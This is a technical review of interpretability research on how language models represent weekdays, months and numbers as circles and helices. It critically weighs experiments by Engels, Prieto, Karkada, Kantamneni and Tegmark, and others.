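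On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues sum up the result as "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is true in the sense that two coordinates in the plane are enough to set which day the later layers count from. But the experiment doesn't show that the models need the circle, because it erases all other information about the day by setting it to the average. The researchers did this on purpose, since a model may keep the same information elsewhere and use it as a backup. The erasure also affects one of their comparisons. Writing to the circle usually worked better than replacing all five main directions with those from another run, but the replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, so it could still carry information about the original day.

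The weekday probe has five adjustable weights per coordinate and only seven days to fit, so it could come close to many arrangements of the days other than a ring. None of the comparison conditions used a different order or shape. The month probe has much less freedom because it has to fit twelve targets. The rings also appear in plots of the two strongest principal components, which use no labels, so I don't doubt that they are there. Together, the plots and the interventions are better evidence than the probe's fit.

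Engels and colleagues also tried the weekday plane the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. Writing to this plane at layer 8 gave a difference of −2.01, slightly weaker than the circular probe's −2.58. But at layer 6, the probe trained on layer 8 had no effect (0.029), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder found something closer to the feature the model uses, and it shows at least that the autoencoder's plane works at both layers.

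### Points inside the circle

The interventions described so far only put the activation at one of seven points on the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also tried a grid of 2,100 positions, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the center, where the circle has radius 1. For each position, they recorded the model's top answer to questions about which day falls two, three, four or five days later. They conclude that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

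This fits Olah's scaling condition. The grid shows how the later layers divide up the plane, but it records only the top answer, so it can't show whether distance represents strength.

This result is hard to reconcile with the cosine and the sine being read separately for different purposes. It does less to decide between one two-dimensional feature and seven one-dimensional ones, because both predict it. Suppose that each weekday has its own direction in the plane and that the next layers score each day by how far the activation reaches along that direction. The day at the nearest angle then scores highest, whatever the activation's distance from the centre, so the plane divides into seven wedges. A model that treats the plane as a single feature and reads off an angle divides it the same way.

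The researchers found a second circle at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It doesn't show up in an ordinary plot because the activation there also contains the starting day and the number of days to count. They fitted and subtracted everything that depends only on the starting day or only on the number, then plotted what remained of Mistral's layer 25 activations. The answers formed a clean ring. The subtraction leaves the ring intact because, as with the small networks, the cosine of a sum is uncorrelated, over all pairs, with any function of just one of its terms.

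Because the model has one circle for the input and another for the output, Engels and colleagues suggested that its late layers might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm, but they did not find neurons that do so. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) recovered the input circle in the related model Llama-3.1-8B, but found that the model adds in base 10 instead of rotating around the circle. So even when an intervention successfully swaps the starting day, we can't infer from it how the model counts on from that day.

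### Between Monday and Tuesday

A ring of seven points could represent seven categories that happen to be in order. A code for time should also have positions for times between the days. In his note for Anthropic, Olah suggests that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a single multi-dimensional feature over a collection of one-dimensional ones.

Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral. They combined "very early" or "very late" with each weekday and projected the phrases' layer 30 activations onto the plane of the plain weekday names. The "very early" version of a day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version closer to the day after. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The sparse autoencoder's rings for Mistral also include a point for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one for "winter" between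 December and January.

These results fill some of the gaps that make a finite set of points a mixture, and Engels and colleagues note that continuity would lower the mixture index. But separate day features could produce the same pattern. "Very late on Monday" might activate a Monday feature strongly and a Tuesday feature weakly, and their sum would lie on the straight line between the two days, slightly inside the circle. The midpoint of that line is at 90% of the radius for neighbouring weekdays and 97% for neighbouring months, so scatter in the activations could easily hide the difference.

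The test also only plots activations. We would learn more by writing a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday into the model and asking for something that depends on the time of day. The grid at layer 5 included such points, but the only possible answers were whole days.

### From "not linear" to "not one-dimensionally linear"

The May 2024 preprint was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, "Linear" became "One-Dimensionally Linear". In a footnote, Engels and colleagues accept the distinction that Olah and others had drawn between non-linear and multi-dimensional features. The new title no longer suggests that the circles contradict the additive reading, so the argument now depends on whether the circles are irreducible.

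The researchers' definition is purely statistical. It depends on how points are distributed over ordinary text, not on what the model does with them, and its relaxed form gives a degree of reducibility that they say may be subjective. The choice of text can therefore change whether a feature counts as reducible, even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, if the texts mentioned only four months, equally common and three apart, the month ring would become the separable square.

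They also considered a definition based on interventions, in which a subspace represents a quantity if swapping its contents between two prompts always changes the output as a full swap would. The subspace is multi-dimensional if no smaller subspace does the same, and reducible if it divides into perpendicular parts that each work on their own. This definition comes closer to testing whether the model uses the circle as a single feature. They didn't make it their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts for each feature, which rules out an automatic search.

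Their search found few circles. In Mistral, they looked through about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found the weekdays and months, but no other obviously interesting feature that was clearly irreducible. They list several possible reasons: they may have failed to recognise some features, the clustering may be too weak, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

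## Month circles made from one-dimensional word features

The month ring in Mistral could be one two-dimensional feature or twelve one-dimensional features that share a plane, and the interventions of Engels and colleagues are consistent with both. Prieto and colleagues make the second explanation plausible by showing that the months still form a ring in a network whose input features they chose themselves, all of them one-dimensional.

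### A network whose features are known

The network is an *autoencoder*, which compresses its input into fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. Prieto and colleagues made the inputs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded very common words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they wrote a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each word that occurs in the block. This gave about 1.6 million lists for training.

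The autoencoder compresses a list f to 1,000 numbers with a matrix W, and reconstructs it as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of W is the direction for word i, and b is a list of constants. The compressed activation is the sum of the columns for the words present, so it exactly satisfies the 2022 definition of a linear representation, with one direction per word.

The twelve month columns lie in calendar order around a circle when plotted along their top two principal components. The same analysis of the raw lists, without a network, also gives a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August.

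The month columns must spread over many more dimensions than the two in which they form a circle. A linear decoder can recover almost perfectly which months a text mentions, explaining 98% of the variance. Two coordinates would not be enough for this, because a text with January and July would land on the same point as one with April and October. In a three-dimensional plot, the ring already waves up and down.

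### How interference helps

The autoencoder reconstructs word i as

ReLU( |wᵢ|²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other words j. The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum is the interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* treated interference mainly as noise that a network keeps small and a ReLU removes. But a text that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so some spillover from one direction to the other improves the guess. Prieto and colleagues found that "Christmas" on its own comes back as only 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out texts that contain it, the other words bring the reconstruction closer to 1.

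Suppose, as an idealised case, that the columns for the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, the best choice for an autoencoder without a ReLU. Before the constant b is added, December's score is 0.17 for a text that mentions only December. November and January add 0.14 each, so the score is 0.46 for a text that mentions all three. Mentioning June, on the opposite side of the circle, would subtract 0.17. If a text mentions all twelve months, the contributions cancel.

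This reconstruction is crude, but it needs only small weights. The squared lengths of the twelve columns add up to 2, whereas columns long enough to make interference unnecessary have a squared length of about 1 each and add up to 12. For the full vocabulary, the totals are roughly 1,000 and 10,000. Because weight decay penalises these totals, it favours shared directions.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with clusters of related words, such as sports terms. The clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions, weaker in one with 800, and clear again when they added weight decay. This supports the general argument but is less direct evidence about the month ring.

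### When the ring disappears

The researchers also trained small autoencoders on artificial lists of only twelve months, in which neighbouring months tend to occur together. The arrangement changed with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the twelve months |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | An ordered circle |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs, in which an active month pushes its partner's score below zero and the ReLU removes it |
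| 12 | Twelve perpendicular directions, with no ring |

In the Wikipedia data, too, the months no longer formed a circle once the network had enough dimensions. The circle disappeared at fewer dimensions than the ordering of the Roman numerals from I to X did.

This kind of ring forms only when a model has too few dimensions to give each word feature its own direction. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues formed circles even though it had 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, enough to give each number its own direction. If a language model's month ring came only from compression, we would expect it to fade in models with many more dimensions available for the months.

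The toy experiment is less clear evidence for twelve separate features than it first seems, because a single circular variable produces all the correlations among its twelve separate input values. To generate each list, Prieto and colleagues drew an angle for the time of year, then included each month with a probability that depended on how close it was to that angle.

These word lists also differ from the activations that Engels and colleagues studied. The autoencoder's mechanism depends on words being active together, but there is no obvious reason for an activation at the word "Monday" to contain several weekdays at once. Prieto and colleagues also found a month ring in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task.

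### Is a digit present, or does it have a value?

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature to explain circles that form without correlated inputs. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can recover, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A *value-coding* feature is a real number that a linear function can recover, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

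Their examples of value-coding are a network that adds modulo 113 and one that learns the compass direction between pairs of American cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appears only once in the data, so no two inputs tend to occur together. In the city network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the value-coding directions, or removed only those:

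| Network | Accuracy, intact | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

By these definitions, a digit on a number circle is both kinds, since a linear classifier can pick out the digit 7 and a linear function can read the cosine of its angle. The definitions classify what can be read from an activation, but they don't settle which features the model has. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the parts of the number helix might be value-coding components of whole numbers.

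Their practical test is whether the inputs occur together in the data. This gives a clear answer for modular addition, where the digits have to be value-coding, but not for language models, because numbers in ordinary text are far from independent and even the frequencies of number tokens can produce periodic codes. The test also doesn't show what a code is used for. Months occur together in text, so their ring could start as a by-product of compression, but in Mistral the position on the ring also determines which month the later layers count from.

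Prieto and colleagues conclude that month rings need not undermine either the one-dimensional or the additive reading of the linear representation hypothesis. They are less sure about value-coding features, which they say could conflict with additivity or be an exception to it, because scaling a feature that encodes a cosine changes the cosine value it represents.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use a definition that avoids the conflict. They write an activation as

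ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + ρ₃v₃ + …

Each ρ is a non-negative number that measures how strongly a feature is present, and each v is a unit vector whose direction gives the feature's value. For a month feature, v would point in one direction for March and another for April, and ρ could grow without changing the month, as Olah's scaling condition requires. This definition treats presence and value as two aspects of the same feature.

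### Time of year as a hidden variable

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ring mathematically, without assuming that one activation contains several months. The derivation is for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate a score for how much more often they occur near each other than chance would predict.

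Their main assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. For example, January and March have the same score as June and August. In the 12-by-12 table of scores, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are cosines and sines. The cosine and sine of the same period have equal weight, so they form a circle rather than an ellipse.

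Each period that fits into the year has its own circle, and the circle with the longest period has the greatest weight if the score fades smoothly with distance. Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential fade fits the Wikipedia data well. The table below shows what their formula implies for twelve months when the fade is very slow, the case most favourable to the main circle.

| Period in months | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
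|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 63% | 17% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Even then, the yearly circle accounts for less than two thirds of the variance. The faster waves make the ring ripple through other dimensions, as in the autoencoder. Modell and colleagues found such ripples in Mistral, where the weekday and month loops look flat in two dimensions but also vary along a third. They suggest that a model might bend its curves because the extra dimensions make more functions of the month linearly readable. But ripples also occur in word embeddings, which have no later layers to read them, so they can be explained without this benefit.

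The derivation also covers sequences that do not repeat, such as years. It predicts that years form an open curve made of waves, and that a linear probe can read the year from this curve more precisely as more waves are included. The curve in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, where so many articles cluster that the symmetry breaks. Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted month and year shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. However, the derivation applies only to word embeddings, and even there it usually predicts only the relative sizes of the waves correctly, not their absolute size.

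The researchers then removed the apparent cause of the ring. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when finding the plane, because the word is also a verb.)

The circular order remains after the month pairs are deleted because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so such words are enough to determine each month's position. A table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words restored the ring, but using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not. In a model of this effect, the seasonal signal grows with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes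 only 144 entries, too few to disturb the signal in a large vocabulary.

This result weakens the idea that the ring consists of twelve parts, because the months are a few of the many words arranged by time of year, which is continuous. It does not show that a model has a single feature for the time of year. The continuous variable is in the statistics of the text, while a word embedding gives each word its own fixed vector and has no input for a date between two months.

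### Distance in time and distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues leave the data aside and ask what a curve would look like if it did represent a continuous quantity. They assume that each value of the quantity has its own direction and that neighbouring values have neighbouring directions. They also assume that, for two nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is some function g(d²). The squared straight-line distance between the vectors is then

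2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

Each short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the step in the quantity, and so is the length of any longer path.

For the 365 dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.97. Colours gave only weak support. Twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small did not fit at first, because recent years were too far apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909.

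A logarithmic timeline is plausible, but the researchers chose it after the plain one had failed. The distances agreed only after they also projected the text embeddings onto a few principal components. The fit shows that distance along these curves can be meaningful, but not that a feature is continuous, because the framework assumes continuity for these curves and would equally allow a feature with twelve separate values.

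### Rebuilding the colour wheel from eight features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the one-dimensional reading for curves in general. It argues that if a representation is a sum of single features, its curved structure should also appear in the features' values, even without their directions.

To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents, trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. They gave the embedding model 374 colours as six-digit hex codes and recorded the values of eight latents that respond to colour. Principal component analysis of these values recovered the curved arrangement found in the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. The same latents also respond to colour words in several languages and to paintings, so they do more than detect patterns in the hex codes. Twelve latents for months gave a similar result for the 366 possible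 dates.

Since the test ignores directions, the order must come from latents that are partly active together. If each date activated only its own month's latent, all twelve months would be equally far apart and could not form a ring. The result therefore shows that graded values of single features can fill in the positions between months or hues.

This match does not show that these latents are the real components of the representation. Suppose a model had one continuous colour circle, with eight detectors spaced evenly around it, each responding more strongly to closer hues. The table of their values would have the same shift symmetry as the month scores, and the analysis would again return a circle. The researchers also picked the latents and filtered the colours by looking through the data, which is reasonable for an illustration but makes the match less surprising.

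A theorem in the same paper would settle the matter if its assumptions held, but it assumes single features from the start, so it cannot be used to argue that a colour or month ring consists of them. It assumes that activations are exactly sums of a few non-negative features, and that every combination of features occurs with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, the axes of a plane could not be rotated freely, because no other set of features would describe the activations as economically. A smaller set would sometimes need at least twice as many features for one input.

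### What lies between December and January

In his note for Anthropic, Olah tentatively treats continuity between the named points as some evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature, not as a definition of one.

Models do have such in-between points, including "very early on Monday" in Mistral and the dates that lie between the month points in the OpenAI and Gemini embeddings. But separate month features can produce them too, as with the weekdays. In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, a text that mentions both December and January produces the point halfway between them. In a continuous code for the time of year, the same point would represent a single date around New Year. The two cases look the same on a plot, so continuity of position alone is weak evidence for a single feature.

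Olah's second question, whether some directions in the plane are special, separates the cases better. In the autoencoder, some are special by construction, because the output has one entry for each month word and none for the angles in between. In the modular-addition network of He and colleagues, the neurons spread evenly around each circle, and no direction is special.

The seasonal words found by Karkada and colleagues are evidence against special directions for months in a language model. If "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" have their own positions around the ring, the twelve months are only the most regular of many points on it. A one-dimensional account can include these words by adding a feature for each, but it then needs many features to describe what a single angle can. The plane is therefore the simpler unit for the time of year, although a model could still have learned to use only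 the twelve month points when it counts months.

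## The number helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Unlike months, numbers keep increasing as their last digits repeat, so a model that adds has to keep track of both the last digit and the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a code that represents both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models correctly added 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, respectively. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, whose neurons have a simpler form than Llama's.

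### Four periods and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every integer from 0 to 360 and recorded the activations after its first layer. They used Fourier analysis to measure how strongly these activations rise and fall with each period. Among the short periods, 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added 100, partly because it was strong in the analysis and partly because our number system is decimal.

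The peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept this period because it mattered in their later interventions and because many neurons respond to it.

From 0 to 99, the first principal component of the activations also grows almost linearly with the number. It jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently, so the researchers fitted the helix only to numbers below 100.

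"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fits the helix by reducing each activation to 100 principal components, then using linear regression to find the directions for the line and the four circles. These models read from left to right, so the activation at the first number of "23 + 5" can't depend on the 5. The regression therefore has only 100 distinct points to fit, one for each first number from 0 to 99. It fits them with nine functions, one for the line and two for each circle. Fitted circles with longer periods tend to be larger.

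Such waves are common in other models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports them in the number embeddings of a range of open models, with OLMo 2 32B as an exception. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports the same frequencies in every model it surveyed.

### Replacing a number with a point on the helix

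To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix point for one number, such as 23, into a sum that starts with another, such as 71 + 5, and measured how much the score of the new answer, 28, went up. They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- the full activation from a run on 23 + 5
- the nine principal components along which the activations vary most
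- the four circles without the line
- a polynomial in n with nine powers

The table gives the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of prompts, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | a + b | a − 23 | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 | a mod 2 | Solve x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 | 0.98 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 1.11 | 4.56 |
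| Circles | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 | 1.12 | 4.34 |
| PCA | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 | 1.00 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 0.88 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full activation. The degree-nine polynomial does badly because it can turn at most eight times, whereas a wave of period 10 turns about twenty times between 0 and 99. The helix also beats PCA, which keeps real activations but selects directions only by how much the activations vary along them.

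The line adds little, raising the effect from 6.83 to 7.21. Size may still matter for addition, because the circle of period 100 already encodes it, with a different point for each number from 0 to 99.

The helix is fitted to 100 numbers, so it has much less freedom to overfit than the weekday probe, which was fitted to seven days. Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked for overfitting directly. When they shuffled the order of the numbers and fitted the helix again, patching it in no longer had an effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, and it still outperformed PCA.

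In another test, they fitted a simpler helix, with 100 as its only period, to all the numbers except those ending in 3, then checked where the missing numbers fell. Each landed roughly in its place. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. The curve is therefore smooth enough to predict numbers left out of the fit, but only to within a few units.

These controls show that the order of the numbers matters and that smooth curves without short periods are not enough. But none of the alternatives gives each last digit its own direction, with no circular order among the ten. That comparison would better test whether the number code has to be circular or only has to keep the ten digits distinct.

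The helix is also incomplete, since it does worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last result is the strongest evidence of this, because the model only has to repeat the number it has just read. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that other tasks may use structure outside the helix. They are confident that GPT-J depends on the helix for addition, because removing the helix directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

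### From two helices to a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, applied to the helix. They describe four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs (the model's layers of neurons) numbered 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b.
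4. MLPs 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the score of the answer.

Much of this has good support. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of these heads mainly carry the helices of a and b. The researchers also identified the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. Their inputs vary periodically with a, b and a + b, most often with the helix's four periods. When the researchers replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real inputs.

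They suspect that the neurons do the multiplication in step 3 using the clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. They take the helix for a + b as strong evidence for the clock, since producing it is the clock's central step. But a pizza network also ends with a circle for the answer, so the answer helix does not show which method produced it.

The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the answer helix accounts for less of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's more complicated neurons may allow other methods. Feucht and colleagues later identified 28 neurons that Llama reuses for addition in several domains.

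GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it reads its answer from a helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Errors of 10 would be expected if the model scored each candidate answer by how close it lies to the correct one on each of the four circles, with the circles weighted equally.

| Answer is off by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
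|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer off by 10 scores almost as high as the correct one, while an answer off by 1 scores far lower. The last row shows that 50 and 150 cannot be distinguished using the circles, although sums go up to 198. The line can separate them, and so could a circle of period 200, a period that appeared often in the scores individual neurons give to possible answers.

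Kantamneni and Tegmark trace GPT-J's addition errors to its final scores, which have a strong period of 10 and a slight tilt towards smaller numbers. They first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers 10 too low were no more common than other errors when the last digits added up to more than 10.

### Does the helix count against linearity?

Kantamneni and Tegmark present the test with numbers ending in 3 as further evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that the helix fits Olah's description of a feature manifold (a continuous curve or surface of feature values), although Olah treats continuity only as tentative evidence.

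The argument for a helix counts against the claim that a model stores a number only along one line. It is still compatible with the additive reading, because the fitted helix is by construction a sum of fixed directions, weighted by n and by sines and cosines of n.

The fit's form, a sum of waves, could not have been evidence against additivity, because any arrangement of 100 points can be written as a constant plus 99 sine and cosine waves, with periods of 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 2. The discovery is that just a few of these waves are enough for addition.

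The last token is a better test of additivity because its activation has to hold a, b and their sum at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark model this activation as three helices added together, one for each number. The fit could easily have failed, since the language model might have stored each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers in its own way. It worked well in patching, which is direct evidence that number features combine by addition. In some layers, the helix for a + b alone did better than 27 principal components.

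The one-dimensional reading can also fit the helix if we count each wave as a separate feature. The helix would then be a line, a parity direction and six waves. To rule this out, we need to show that the waves belong together, which is the purpose of the definition of an irreducible feature.

### Which parts of the helix are independent

Engels and colleagues use two indices to test whether a feature splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. No published work appears to have measured these indices on the number helix. The calculation below is original to this reference and assumes an exact helix, with every number from 0 to 99 equally common.

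The nine functions give only eight dimensions because the period-2 sine, sin(πn), is zero for every whole number n. Period 2 therefore contributes a single parity direction, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that the fitted size of this sine was negligible.

Parity is independent of the period-5 circle. The circle depends only on the remainder after division by 5, and each remainder occurs with ten even and ten odd numbers. A code made only of these two parts would therefore be reducible. The two parts together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 must end in 7. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem, which McCracken and colleagues use in their account of modular addition.

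The period-10 circle depends on both parts:

cos(2πn/10) = cos(πn) · cos(4πn/5)

sin(2πn/10) = −cos(πn) · sin(4πn/5)

The factor cos(πn) is the parity direction, and the other factor depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 5. The digits 2 and 7, for example, share a point on the period-5 circle but lie opposite each other on the period-10 circle, and parity determines which of the two opposite points a digit occupies.

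Once this circle is present, the five dimensions that encode the last digit no longer split into independent parts. Ten equally likely points could split this way only if they formed a two-by-five grid. One part would have two values and take up one dimension, and the other would have five values, each shared by a pair of digits, and take up the remaining four. Because these five points would span four dimensions, every function of the pairs would be linear in the coordinates, including the function that is 1 for one pair and 0 for the others. However the digits are paired, that function contains a wave of period 5/2, which the helix lacks.

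So the period-10 circle makes the exact code for the last digit non-separable. In GPT-J, that circle tends to be larger than the period-5 and period-2 circles, so the dependence isn't minor.

The mixture condition gives the opposite result. All even numbers have the same parity value, so half the points lie exactly in a space with one fewer dimension. The mixture index is therefore at least 0.5, higher than the 0.475 of the weekday cluster in GPT-2, however strongly the code's other dimensions depend on each other. This seems to me a weakness of the condition, because every number has a parity, even though a shift can make the parity value zero for either the even or the odd numbers.

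### Separating size from the last digit

If the line is exact, it determines the number and so every other coordinate, including those for the last digit. But a small amount of noise removes most of that information. Identifying the last digit takes 3.32 bits. If we leave aside numbers near 0 and 99, where the ends of the range give extra clues, a line with normally distributed errors gives the following:

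| Typical error of the line, in units | Information about the last digit, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations and got an R² of 0.997, which leaves a typical error of about 1.6 units. The actual error is probably larger, because 50 components give a lot of freedom to fit 100 numbers. When they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They suggest that models use circles to protect against this imprecision.

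The circle of period 100 also encodes size, and it overlaps with the line. From 0 to 99, its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with n, and their fitted directions are not perpendicular either. If the line and the circle are both blurred by a few units, the eight dimensions come close to splitting into two independent features, a three-dimensional one for size and a five-dimensional one for the last digit.

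That split depends on all numbers being equally common. In ordinary text, round numbers are likely to be more common, which would make parity and the period-5 circle slightly dependent on each other. Engels and colleagues' method for estimating their indices would also miss much of this structure, because it works on two dimensions at a time and the code for the last digit takes up five.

Among those five dimensions, the ones with period 5 could be part of the shape of a single digit loop, but GPT-J seems to encode parity (period 2) separately. A closed loop of ten points can have ripples with periods 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, like the ripples in the month ring. Faster ripples are weaker in a smooth loop, so if period 2 were just one of these ripples, period 10/3 should be stronger. Kantamneni and Tegmark singled out period 2 and not 10/3.

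### Ribbons, tori and borrowed shapes

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix works better than a few alternatives, but they did not search systematically for the best shape. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues ran that search on the same three models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026). They also asked whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study or to a related one.

They used two-digit addition and multiplication and took the activations at the final equals sign, just before the model answers. In five layers of each model, they looked at 108 quantities, such as the last digit of the answer, the carry or the larger of the two numbers. They use *cell* to mean one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and method of preparing the activations, of which there are three.

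For each quantity, they found the directions along which the average activation changes with its value, then fitted several shapes within those directions. They compared the shapes by their *Bayesian evidence*, which is the probability of the data under a shape, averaged over all the ways the shape could be stretched and turned. This average penalises a shape for being more flexible than necessary to fit the data. The table shows which shape had the highest evidence in each of 1,457 cells, where s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

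| Shape | What it consists of | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | One circle, s, and s times each of the circle's coordinates | 1,208 |
| Torus | Two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Smooth curve | s, s² and s³ | 13 |
| Circle | One circle | 4 |
| Open helix | One circle and s | 2 |

A *ribbon* is a helix whose radius changes steadily as the number grows, like a spring that is wider at one end. It won mostly for quantities that cover a wide range, such as the sum. A *torus* is the surface of a doughnut, where two angles specify each point. Both angles turn as the value increases, but at different rates. The torus won most often for last digits, although a single circle might seem the natural choice for them.

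Although the open helix won only twice, the results are less of a setback for the helix than that suggests. Kumar and colleagues tested a helix with a single period, not the four-period one that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted. A torus with periods 10 and 5 is two of the circles in that larger helix. The ribbon includes the open helix as a special case, so it wins whenever the radius changes enough to detect. With thousands of problems per cell, even a small change can be enough. Kumar and colleagues describe the ribbon as a refinement of the helix.

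Like the helix, all these shapes are sums of fixed directions. The comparison can therefore show which functions of the number a model stores, but not whether the model stores them additively.

Kumar and colleagues introduced a new test of where a shape comes from. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to encode the last digit could instead encode the product 21. They listed such related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations and fitted the shape again. They called the shape *owned* if its advantage over the smooth curve grew, and *inherited* if the advantage shrank or stayed the same.

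They judged 81% of the shapes in 1,330 cells to be inherited. None of the 217 shapes for the answer's digits and the carries belonged to those quantities themselves, compared with 108 of the 252 shapes for quantities such as the larger of the two numbers or the difference between them.

"Inherited" is too strong a label for what the test shows. A shape counts as inherited if removing the related quantities weakens it at all, even if it remains by far the best fit. The researchers also removed the directions of the digits when testing a whole number, and those of the whole number when testing each digit. A number and its last digit can therefore each count as inherited from the other, and the result does not show which came first. The researchers expected from the start that the last digit of a product would count as inherited, because it is a function of quantities they removed.

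Finally, they removed the directions that each shape occupies. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 when they removed all the directions found for the quantity. The shapes therefore account for 61% of the effect, although each takes up at most five dimensions and the full set has a median of nine. In Llama, the shapes account for 42%. Owned shapes affected the output in 41% of cells, and inherited ones in 42%.

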